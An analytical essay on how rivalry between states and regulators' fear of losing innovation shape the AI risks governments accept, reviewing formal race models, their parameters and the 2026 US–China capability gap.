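# How competition and regulatory caution affect the AI risks that states accept

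## What it means for a state to tolerate AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) offers governments economic growth, scientific results and military power. It also brings dangers, from ordinary software failures to large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and the loss of human control over very capable systems. Governments decide how much danger to accept in return for the benefits, usually implicitly, when they pass or postpone a law, fund a data center or exempt an army from regulation. The choices with the widest consequences concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

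One common explanation for the AI risks states accept is that rivalry for leadership pushes them to accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. Another is that regulators worry about losing innovation and would loosen their rules even without a rival. Distinguishing these explanations requires four terms. Risk tolerance is the highest chance of serious harm from AI that a state will accept for a given expected gain. Risk taken is the danger that a state's decisions actually create. Competitive pressure is how much moving faster would raise a state's chance of leading, given what its rivals do. Regulatory caution is a government's readiness to delay, restrict or attach conditions to AI before anyone has shown harm.

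### One state, two thresholds

Suppose a state values safe leadership in AI at 100 and a disaster at 0. It can launch a program now, with probability *p* of disaster, or it can wait. Launching is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) on average. If waiting is worth *W*, the state launches whenever

*p* ≤ 1 − *W*/100.

With no rival, the state loses little by waiting. It can launch later and more safely, so *W* is 90, and the state will launch now at up to 10% risk. If a rival has an 80% chance of taking the lead while the state waits, and the state values life under the rival's lead at 40, waiting is worth 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 50. The state will then launch now at up to 50% risk.

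The state dislikes disaster exactly as much as it did before, but waiting has become worse, so a safe launch now beats it by 50 points instead of 10. This is why the definition of tolerance includes the words "for a given expected gain". Tolerance is a schedule of how much risk the state accepts for each level of gain, here one percentage point of risk for each point of gain. The rival has increased the gain from launching, so the state accepts more risk under the same schedule.

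The risk a state takes may not change in step with either threshold. If the program has a 30% chance of causing disaster, the state waits when it is alone and launches when it has a rival, so rivalry raises the risk taken from zero to 30%. If engineers reduce the chance to 5%, the state launches in both cases, and an outsider would see no effect from the rivalry.

A state that values disaster at −100 really is less tolerant of risk. The highest risk it will accept is (100 − *W*)/200, which is 5% without a rival and 25% with one. With a rival, it therefore accepts more risk than the more tolerant state does without one, so ranking the two states by the risk they accept in those situations would reverse their order of tolerance.

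Regulatory caution is separate from risk tolerance. A government might require six months of testing before launch, which lowers *p* but delays the launch. A state with little tolerance for disaster may still have few such rules if its officials think the danger is small. Rules can also loosen when states aren't competing for the lead. For example, if investors go abroad while the state waits, *W* might fall from 90 to 80, and the state would then launch with *p* as high as 20%.

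### Competitive pressure as a slope

The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, argued that a high-stakes race makes all parties more willing to cut corners on safety. A reader objected that competition often rewards safety, since people pay more for safe cars. In reply, Dafoe defined competitive pressure as ∂*P*/∂*s*, the rate at which a competitor's probability of winning, *P*, rises with its own investment in winning, *s*, when the other side's investment is held fixed.

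Suppose, for illustration, that a state can gain three months by skipping tests. If it is level with its rival, the three months might raise its chance of leading from 50% to 65%. If it is two years ahead, they might raise it from 98% to 99%, and if it is two years behind, from 1% to 2%. If leading is worth 60 points more than following, as in the example above, skipping tests is worth 9 points in the close race and 0.6 in the other two cases. A state that is far ahead therefore gains almost nothing by accepting more danger, however bad losing would be for it. Skipping tests also barely changes a state's chance of leading when luck decides the winner, even if the rivals are level.

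Pressure is different from stakes, though talk of an "AI race" usually treats them as the same. Pressure also depends on belief, because officials act on the gap they think exists. It affects competitors differently. Dafoe expects rising pressure to drive some out of the contest, while those who remain put more into winning and less into everything else. He adds that this can happen even when the danger falls only on the competitor that takes the risk. The problem is worse when risk is shared, meaning that harm falls on all states whichever of them caused it.

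### Four claims

The oldest of the four claims is that competition makes states accept more risk. Dafoe wrote that "researchers, labs, companies, and countries" in a winner-take-all race each have a strong incentive to cut corners, and extended the point to any value that a competitor can trade for performance. In a later interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that when one group gains an advantage, the others must eventually adopt whatever produced it or lose their resources. The claim that states accept more risk could mean either that they move along an unchanged schedule, as in the example, or that the schedule shifts. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues the second, that industry labs and AI safety organizations have promoted risk tolerances "skewed by a purported AI arms race" and have taken decisions about acceptable danger away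 from democratic control. If that is right, the schedule could shift even without a real race.

Others claim that competition can instead make states accept less risk, because a leader needs AI that is reliable, controllable and trusted. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), a paper from the research organization RAND, separates the sprint to build the most advanced systems from the marathon to accumulate net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. It builds on Charles Perrow's theory that complex technological systems produce accidents as a normal part of their operation. If so, the country that absorbs accidents best has an advantage, and the paper says this ability also benefits actors that do not win outright. A 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives a more immediate reason to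 limit risk, arguing that armies and companies will be slow to adopt the most powerful models until they are confident that the technology is reliable, effective and controllable. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cites aviation as a precedent, since American investigators published transparent analyses of crashes and the country turned those failures into a competitive advantage.

However, trust does not automatically favor the United States. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) also argues that public trust and safety will decide the outcome of the AI race, but suggests that China may already be years ahead in using AI in factories, ports and hospitals.

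These two claims conflict less than they seem to. Dafoe answered the objection about cars by counting as "safety" only what does not also improve performance. A military buyer will pay for a system that follows orders. But a precaution against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other countries does not improve the product, and that is the kind of precaution competitors would drop in a race. Rivalry could well make AI more reliable while also increasing the risk that countries share.

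The third claim is that regulators relax rules because they fear losing innovation, whether or not they could ever lead the AI race. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 newsletter essay, splits the American debate into two variables, a rule's effect on innovation and the size of the lead over China. The essay rejects the choice between regulation and leadership as a false dilemma, but it documents how often people invoke it. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, told Congress during a hearing on data privacy that American companies must be free to innovate in areas like facial recognition or fall behind Chinese competitors. His argument combines the fear of losing innovation with the fear of losing the lead, so the two will be hard to separate using American evidence alone. Europe is a better test because it has loosened some of its AI rules while well behind the frontier.

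The last claim is that cautious rules reshape an industry and so change a government's later choices about risk. Navigating AI Risks gives some hopeful examples. Stronger car safety requirements in the 1960s led to new technologies such as airbags and antilock brakes. When Congress limited cardholders' liability for fraud in 1974, payment networks had to bear the losses, and they developed one of the first commercial uses of neural networks to detect fraud. Officials could also learn enough about AI models from audits and reporting duties to write narrower rules later. The essay concedes that badly designed rules can instead scare companies away from harmless work, so the direction of this feedback depends on the rule.

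The claims lead to different expectations for a leader, a follower that might catch up, and a state that cannot lead.

| Claim | Leader | Follower | State that cannot lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition raises the risk accepted | Takes more risk as the gap closes, little extra when far ahead | Takes most risk when catching up looks possible | Has no reason to change, since speed won't win it the lead |
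| Competition lowers it | Tests more, because its own army and firms must trust the systems | Competes on reliability and wide use | Invests in resilience and demands assurance from foreign suppliers |
| Fear of losing innovation relaxes rules | Relaxes even with a comfortable lead | Relaxes when firms or investors threaten to leave, whatever the gap | Relaxes too |
| Cautious rules change later choices | Gains testing expertise that makes later caution cheaper, or loses its lead and feels more pressure | Builds a safer niche, or falls too far back for speed to matter | Has few developers left to resist new rules, or depends on foreign models it cannot control |

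The right-hand column is the most useful for separating explanations. If states with no prospect of leading loosen their rules as readily as the United States does, competition for first place cannot fully explain the loosening. Counting competition for investment would save the first claim, but "competition" would then cover almost any economic motive. Evidence from followers is harder to interpret because the prediction depends on how far behind they are and how hostile the rivalry is. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a weak follower holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up.

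### Who leads and who follows in late 2026

The United States leads in frontier AI, and China follows by a matter of months. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a common index, found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The American frontier consists largely of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while China has dozens of competitive developers, according to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a Chinese model from June 2026 comparable to an OpenAI model from the previous December. On hacking ability alone, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), put two leading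 Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which "all but erased" the American lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). However, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. By November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party had concluded that the assumed six-month lag "no longer holds" in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. Most other countries are further behind. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centered AI, reports that a small number of countries still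 account for most advanced model development and large-scale computing, even as more governments pursue AI capacity of their own.

The committees' main example is a September report by an American developer that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. That five-month gap is within the range UK AISI had already measured. The new finding was that a Chinese developer had matched an unusually large American jump on the usual schedule. UK AISI had said its results could not predict whether that would happen.

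A lead that looks small in scores can still take months to close. Stanford HAI put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, and Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). On Dafoe's definition, the slope could be steep at a gap like this, if a few months' lead is worth having. Navigating AI Risks argued in 2023 that the American lead seemed large enough to leave time for guardrails, even if they slowed innovation. The narrow gap weakens that argument, though the case for guardrails may survive on other grounds.

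### Reading tolerance from what states do

No one can observe a state's tolerance directly, because it is a threshold, and a decision shows only which side of it a case fell on. If a government approves a model that it believes carries a 10% chance of serious harm, its tolerance is at least 10% for the gain it expected. It might have refused at 11%, or accepted 60%. Even inferring that minimum requires knowing how dangerous the government thought the model was and what it expected to lose by waiting. Officials seldom publish either. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* treats the lack of explicit thresholds as a problem in itself, because it leaves developers to judge what risk is acceptable.

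Researchers therefore infer tolerance from indirect evidence. For its chapter on policy, Stanford HAI used national strategies, legislative records, and data on congressional witnesses and public procurement. Laws are the easiest of these to count, but they are easy to misread. American federal policy moved toward deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills, so estimates of American tolerance depend on whether one counts federal or state decisions. In 2022, China required companies to submit security assessments of their recommendation algorithms, and Navigating AI Risks took such rules as a sign that Beijing does not put AI leadership above everything else. That may be right, but strict control over what citizens see is weak evidence of how large a chance of catastrophe a government would accept.

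Delays are also ambiguous. A government may postpone a safety duty because it accepts more danger, or because the technical standards aren't ready. Exemptions can be clearer evidence. If a government exempts its armed forces from a test that it still requires of hospitals, it probably expects a larger gain from military use. Spending on safety at least commits money, though a bigger budget may reflect a growing danger as easily as a falling tolerance. Statements require the least of a government, and they can also serve to justify a policy. The House Homeland Security Committee described China's shrinking lag in a report that also recommends building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, and the description helps make the case for that spending.

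The timing of a government's decision helps explain it more than any single piece of evidence does. If a government drops a planned test soon after a rival releases a strong model, and nobody has learned anything new about the danger, competitive pressure is the most likely cause. If it drops the same test after a developer threatens to move abroad, and the rival has made no recent advance, fear of losing innovation is the better explanation. If new safety results arrived the week before, the government may simply think the danger has fallen, which would explain the decision without either motive.

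## Formal models in which rivalry makes states cut safety

A formal model specifies a government's risk tolerance as a set of payoffs, so the modeler doesn't have to infer it from the government's behavior. The modeler can then vary the rivalry while holding the payoffs fixed, and calculate how much risk each player chooses to take. Three models do this for races to build a powerful and risky technology. In all three, rivalry can increase the risk taken even though no player minds disaster any less. The models differ on when this happens, particularly on whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one.

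Each model looks for an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing its own choice alone.

### A race that the best performer always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The game goes like this:

- Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, with every value equally likely.
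- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, for certain.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 after any disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster.

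Because safety comes straight off the score, μ measures how much talent matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 2, the most capable team possible can take every precaution and still beat any team with a capability below 1 that takes none. Putting μ = 2 into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
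|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity never lowers the danger, since without it a team would be just as happy for someone else to win safely. Extra competitors usually raise the danger, because a team's recklessness causes a disaster only if that team wins. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning therefore has less reason to be careful than a team with an even chance. Extra competitors can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

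Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams can take more risk when they know each other's capabilities. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can draw level by choosing *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the most safety the leader can choose before the runner-up would do better by undercutting it. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses safety of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. A team that doesn't know how close its rival is can't make this calculation, and it reduces safety only if it thinks its own capability is low.

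Even here, more knowledge can lower the risk. If μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

The model's weak point is that it leaves out the luck involved in real research. In the model, the leading team always wins, however small its lead, so even the smallest cut in safety can decide the race.

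### Adding luck to a race between states

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this structure but made the better performer only the likelier winner. Two states compete to build a significant military technology, such as a powerful AI system. State *i* has capability *x* and chooses safety *s* between 0 and 1, which leaves it with performance *k* = *x* − *s*. Its expected payoff is

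*s*ᵢ · Pr(*i* wins) + (1 − η) · *s*ⱼ · Pr(*j* wins),

where *j* is the rival and η is enmity. Disaster is worth 0 to both states, whichever of them caused it. The chance of winning follows a logistic curve:

Pr(*i* wins) = exp(*m k*ᵢ) / [exp(*m k*ᵢ) + exp(*m k*ⱼ)].

The new parameter *m*, decisiveness, measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state ahead by 0.25 wins 56% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 4 and 92% if it is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win and the model reduces to the older one. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching through many approaches, and high when a technology is a new iteration of an old one.

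The case in which two states know they are equally capable has a simple solution. Suppose both have chosen the same safety level *s*, so each has a 50% chance of winning, and one considers cutting safety by a tiny amount ε.

- The cut makes disaster more likely by ε, but only if this state wins. The cost is therefore ε/2.
- The cut raises the state's chance of winning by ε*m*/4, because *m*/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at its midpoint.
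- Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − η)*s*, which is η*s*. The gain is therefore ε*m*η*s*/4.

In equilibrium the cost and the gain are equal, so 1/2 = *m*η*s*/4 and

*s* = 2/(*m*η), or 1 if that is smaller.

The published paper doesn't print this formula, but its first proposition leads to the same result. For states that don't know their capabilities, the proposition gives *s* = μ/(2η[*F*(μ) − *F*(0)]), where *F* is the distribution of capability after adding luck. As μ approaches zero, the states become equal, the term in brackets approaches μ*m*/4, and the expression becomes 2/(*m*η). An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), gives conditions for known capabilities that also reduce to 2/(*m*η) when the gap is zero.

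With *m* = 4 and full enmity, each state chooses *s* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each state's average payoff is 0.25. If both chose full safety, each would average 0.5. But then either state could cut its safety to 0.7, win 77% of the time and raise its average payoff to 0.54. The other would respond, and both would end up back at *s* = 0.5. If enmity is half as large, the formula gives *s* = 1 and there is no chance of disaster.

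The slope *m*/4 is competitive pressure in Dafoe's sense, and η*s* is the stake. The model multiplies the two, so even mild rivals may be reckless if speed strongly affects who wins. In this symmetric case, the chance of disaster is zero when *m*η is 2 or less and 75% when *m*η is 8.

So far, only the winner's precautions have affected the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which the loser's precautions matter too, and the risk is higher. In the equal race with *m* = 4 and full enmity, giving both states' precautions the same weight halves safety to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster to 75%. Each state's precautions still slow it down as much as before, but if it wins it gets only half of their benefit. This version probably fits AI better than the original, because American and Chinese developers release models within months of each other and a system that came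 second can still cause an accident.

In a further extension, states differ in how much they mind disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suppose that democracies mind it more, by analogy with evidence that they take greater care to avoid casualties in war. In the model, a democracy then chooses less safety when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy. Whether democracies are more careful about AI is an open question, but the extension shows how one state's tolerance for disaster could affect the risk another takes.

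### What rivals know about each other

If states can see each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster rises when they find that they are close and falls when they find that they are far apart. Solving the equations for *m* = 4 and full enmity gives a 50% risk in a race between equals. If the leader is ahead by 0.94, its lead is large enough that it can choose full safety. The follower chooses safety of 0.33 and wins a quarter of the time, and the total risk is 17%. Higher decisiveness widens the gap between these risks. At *m* = 10, the risk is 80% between equals but only 9% when the leader is ahead by 1.1.

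When capabilities are secret, a state must guess how it compares with its rival. If it believes it is weak, it will cut corners even when its rival is so far ahead that this is pointless, or so far behind that it is unnecessary. Public knowledge prevents that mistake, but it also makes states race when they would otherwise not have known how close they were. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (*m*). In simulations with enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was safer when *m* was below 6 and private knowledge was safer when it was above 6. States that didn't know even their own capability were always at least as safe as states that knew only their own.

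Average safety differs little between private and public knowledge. In a numerical example from the 2022 draft, Emery and colleagues put it at 0.64 with private knowledge and 0.69 with public knowledge when *m* = 4, and at 0.55 and 0.53 when *m* = 7. Enmity and decisiveness can change the chance of disaster by tens of percentage points, so governments deciding whether to publish evaluations probably shouldn't put much weight on this result alone.

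The historical evidence that secrecy makes a race more dangerous is also thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger with the missile race of the 1950s, when the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 American officials had learned that the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. If mistaken beliefs about the gap had driven the buildup, it should then have slowed, but the American force passed 1,000 missiles by 1965. The number of missiles is also a poor measure of how carefully either country built them.

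AI competition is closer to the public case than either superpower's missile program was, because outside groups regularly publish estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models. If decisiveness (*m*) is low, this openness should be mildly reassuring. If it is high, two close rivals can see how close they are, which gives them reason to race harder. No one has measured *m* for AI. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about language models could make states behave as if progress were more certain than it was, and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Those forecasts now look far too slow. The 2022 draft had already described the other possibility, that predictable gains from larger training runs would make small leads highly decisive.

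### States that can wait and learn

In both models so far, each state chooses once. In Stafford and colleagues' model, two states play over many periods. Each can wait until it understands a technology better, and each can see how much the other knows.

- Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and a fixed chance of rising one level at the end of each period.
- In each period, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology that its knowledge allows.
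- A more advanced version is likelier to win. It is also more dangerous if it is at the limit of what the state understands.
- A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster for both states or do neither, in which case the game continues.
- A state that reaches level 3 can deploy safely and is sure to win if it gets there first.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. Since *e* is below 1, either state would rather lose than suffer a disaster. When the game has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the least risk, so their results describe rivals who coordinate fairly well.

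A follower cuts corners on safety only if it strongly wants to avoid losing and its less advanced technology has a real chance of winning; otherwise it waits.

The settings in one of the paper's charts illustrate the size of this effect. Each state has a 1% chance per period of learning more. Each time the follower deploys its best version, it has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. The leader understands technology of that power better, and can use it with a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.95, the follower deploys, because the leader will keep trying and the follower can expect almost certain defeat if it waits. Working the game through gives a 41% chance that the race ends in disaster. If the follower had caught up, both states would have used the weaker technology carefully, and the chance would have been 7%. If enmity is 0.5,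 the follower waits, and the chance of disaster is about 7% whether or not it catches up.

A close race can therefore be much safer than an uneven one, which seems to contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues. The two models differ in what catching up involves. In the game of Stafford and colleagues, a follower catches up by learning, and the same knowledge lets it reach a given level of performance more safely. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, extra capability only lets a state give up some performance for safety and still stay ahead, which it can't do when its rival is just as capable. Which model fits AI better would depend on whether a follower that closes the gap also learns how to control what it has built. A state that caught up mainly by copying might gain the performance without that understanding, in which case the more pessimistic model of Emery-Xu and colleagues would be the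 better guide.

Stafford and colleagues also find that the leader may take more risk when it faces a reckless follower, because winning quickly is one way to stop the follower from causing a disaster. The paper suggests reducing enmity, since in the model lower enmity never increases the danger. It warns against concluding that other countries should help the follower catch up, or help the leader pull so far ahead that the follower gives up. Laboratory experiments on how people behave when they fall behind partly test the claim about followers.

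### Risk compensation

Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. A state may deploy a weapon it had previously thought too dangerous, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation.

In the paper's main example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. Stafford and colleagues vary the chance that a state causes a disaster each time it deploys the most advanced version it can. They hold everything else fixed, including a 5% chance of disaster from a version one level below a state's knowledge. As the advanced version gets safer, the states' behavior changes in two jumps, at about 20% and about 17%. Calculating the total chance of disaster on either side of these jumps gives the following:

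| Chance of disaster per deployment of the most advanced version | What the states do | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait while one is ahead, and use the safer version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the safer version and the follower waits, but both use the most advanced version if they draw level | 9% |
| 16% | Both use the most advanced version they have, whatever their positions | 17% |

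Engineers who cut the risk of the advanced version from 22% to 16% would make a disaster about four times as likely. Further cuts would reduce the total risk, because the states are already deploying everything and cannot become less cautious. But even at 5%, the lowest value in the example, the total risk would be slightly above the original 4%.

Compensation is weaker between bitter enemies. They are already willing to deploy dangerous systems, so safer technology is more likely to help. Sharing safety research is therefore most clearly useful between the rivals least likely to agree to it. Stafford and colleagues illustrate compensation with fully autonomous weapons, which they say major powers have held back from using because of the risk of horrific mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might be just enough to persuade those powers to use them.

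The result depends on safety research improving only the most dangerous version. Research that made the weaker version safer could encourage states to use that one instead, and the paper recommends such research in some cases. The result also depends on states leaving some systems unused. If developers already release nearly everything they build, the bottom row of the table applies and safety work helps. If governments are keeping some military or cyber system out of use because it is unreliable, a modest gain in reliability could be worse than none.

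### Dropping the assumptions

Most of the danger in these models depends on a real prize for coming first. In the equal race, the safety level 2/(*m*η) rises as η falls until it reaches its cap, and the danger vanishes. In the game of Stafford and colleagues, the danger also vanishes when enmity is low enough. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, low enmity removes the danger only when no team knows any capability. When every team knows all the capabilities, the danger shrinks toward zero as enmity does, but some remains at any enmity above zero. When each team knows only its own capability, the formula still gives about 8% for two teams with μ = 2 as enmity approaches zero. Hostility alone doesn't create a prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that even bitter rivals wouldn't cut many corners over the next generation of fighter jets, because losing that race is only slightly worse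 than winning it. If most of the gains from AI go to countries that use it widely, whoever invented it, η could be small. But states that wrongly believe the winner will gain a decisive advantage cut as many corners as they would if they were right.

The models' result also depends on safety slowing states down. If each unit of safety reduces performance by only *c* units, the equal race gives *s* = 2/(*cm*η), so halving *c* raises safety as much as halving enmity does. With *m* = 4 and full enmity, halving *c* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to zero for both states. If precautions improve performance, *c* is negative and the race itself pushes states toward full safety. The model's result therefore applies only to safety in Dafoe's narrower sense, which excludes anything that also improves performance. In an August 2023 version of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues called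 it restrictive to assume that safety reduces performance at a constant rate and that its effects are known. They added that a state that dislikes uncertainty would invest less in safety research if it didn't know whether the research would work.

States still cut safety when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, but they cut it less. In the equal race, if a rival's disaster is as good for a state as winning, safety rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 25%. Each state then has less to fear from losing to a reckless rival, but it still fears a rival that succeeds safely. Stafford and colleagues likewise find that risk compensation and the dangerous follower both remain when risks are private. The leader, however, no longer has a reason to hurry to prevent its rival's accident. If a disaster would instead harm everyone but harm one state less, that state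 would take more risk, and its rival would become less careful in response.

Treating each state as one decision-maker is the hardest assumption to repair. In the United States, private companies choose most of the precautions and the government decides which ones to require, so it isn't obvious whether such a race has two players or a dozen. The number can change the result a great deal. In the first table, with full enmity and nobody knowing any capabilities, the chance of disaster is zero with two teams and 60% with five. A government that imposed common rules on its own companies would in effect merge several players into one. If it couldn't, the race might be dangerous even though the government wanted a safe one, and the government's risk tolerance would explain very little. Rivalry between states would then no longer directly determine the safety those states choose, although companies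 that are themselves racing could still cut safety for the reasons in the models.

The players in these models have no investors who might leave and no elections to win, so the models can't include the fear of losing innovation, even as a rival explanation. The players also can't stay out of the competition. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that most states never invested in nuclear weapons, and suggest a model in which not entering may be the best choice. Without such a model, the theory doesn't cover a country that loosens its AI rules with no hope of leading. The players can't sign treaties either, since treaties belong to models of mutual restraint.

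The percentages in all three models follow from the chosen parameters, and nobody has estimated *m*, η or the chance of disaster per deployment for any government. The papers on state races use real cases, above all the Manhattan Project, in which physicists went ahead with the first nuclear test despite some worry that it might ignite the atmosphere. But these cases were chosen to illustrate the mechanisms, and a fair test would also need races in which the models predicted corner-cutting and it didn't happen. For AI, it would help to know what officials believed about their rival's position, and about how long a precaution would delay them, when they dropped it.

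## Formal models in which rivals hold back, or one state slows alone

In a one-shot race, a state that takes extra precautions falls behind without getting its rival to slow down, because the rival has already chosen. If rivals can watch each other and change speed, one may slow down because the other does, and both may stay slow because each knows the other would speed up too. Economists published several models of this kind in 2026, some after leaders of American AI companies called for slower development that September. The players in most of these models are companies, so applying the results to governments requires some care.

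### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, modeled two firms that can change speed at any moment. The firms maximize profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The game works like this:

- Each firm advances its capability at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing at full speed).
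- A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. It represents how much capability safety research and institutions can currently handle.
- There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both face a hazard λ, meaning a chance of disaster per year given that none has happened yet. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
- A firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both gain when they advance together.

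Suppose λ is the same everywhere above the threshold, and both firms start exactly on it. They can pace, which here means advancing only as fast as safety does. Their profits then grow at *g*(α − β) a year with no danger. For every dollar of current annual profit, each firm's future profits are worth

1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)],

where *r* is the discount rate. If both race, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard works like extra discounting, and the value is

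1/[*r* + λ − (α − β)].

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

If joint racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety advances at half its full speed, the break-even hazard is 5% a year.

This only compares what the firms get when they do the same thing. Whether pacing or racing is an equilibrium depends on what a firm gains by departing from it alone. To calculate that, one needs α and β separately. With α at 30% and β at 20%, the results are:

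| Hazard above the threshold | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α | 5% to 15% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 15% a year | Only pacing |

The lower cut-off equals the break-even hazard. A firm that races from the threshold earns at least the joint-racing payoff, whatever its rival does, so if that payoff exceeds the payoff from pacing, no threat can deter the firm from racing. The upper cut-off is higher because a leader loses more growth by slowing alone than by slowing with its rival. It gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α if it slows alone, and regains (1 − *g*)β of that if its rival slows too.

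The range in which firms could pace but may still be stuck in a race is therefore (1 − *g*)β wide, or ten percentage points in the example. The parameter β plays much the same role as enmity in the race models. If α − β stays the same, rivals who lose more from each other's progress can remain stuck in a race at higher levels of danger.

Greater danger and faster safety research both favor restraint in this model. In Stafford and colleagues' game, safety research led to risk compensation because it made one risky version less dangerous. Here, safety research raises the level of capability that is safe, so firms give up less growth by waiting for the research.

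At a hazard of 4% a year, both firms in the model race, and this leaves each better off than if both paced, although the chance of disaster within ten years is about one in three. The firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted losses to society. A government presumably counts more of those losses than a company does, but it may also be more concerned about its rival's progress.

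Starting late also makes restraint harder, because systems already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause. With the same growth rates, a discount rate of 15% and a hazard of 8%, two equally capable firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 2.3 years. Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate the parameters, and the rates here are only illustrations. Nobody knows where the safety threshold for frontier AI is, or whether developers have already passed it.

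### Hidden progress

Developers often use a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A firm that stops holding back can race undetected for the length of the lag. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the firm has a lead it will keep.

In the example, with the same 15% discount rate, pacing remains stable with a lag of up to about six months if the hazard is 5.5% a year, one year if it is 6%, and three years if it is 8%. If the hazard is below 5%, even full transparency does not make pacing stable, and if it is above 15%, pacing is stable however long the lag. Transparency therefore matters most when the hazard is only slightly above the break-even level. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator track their internal models.

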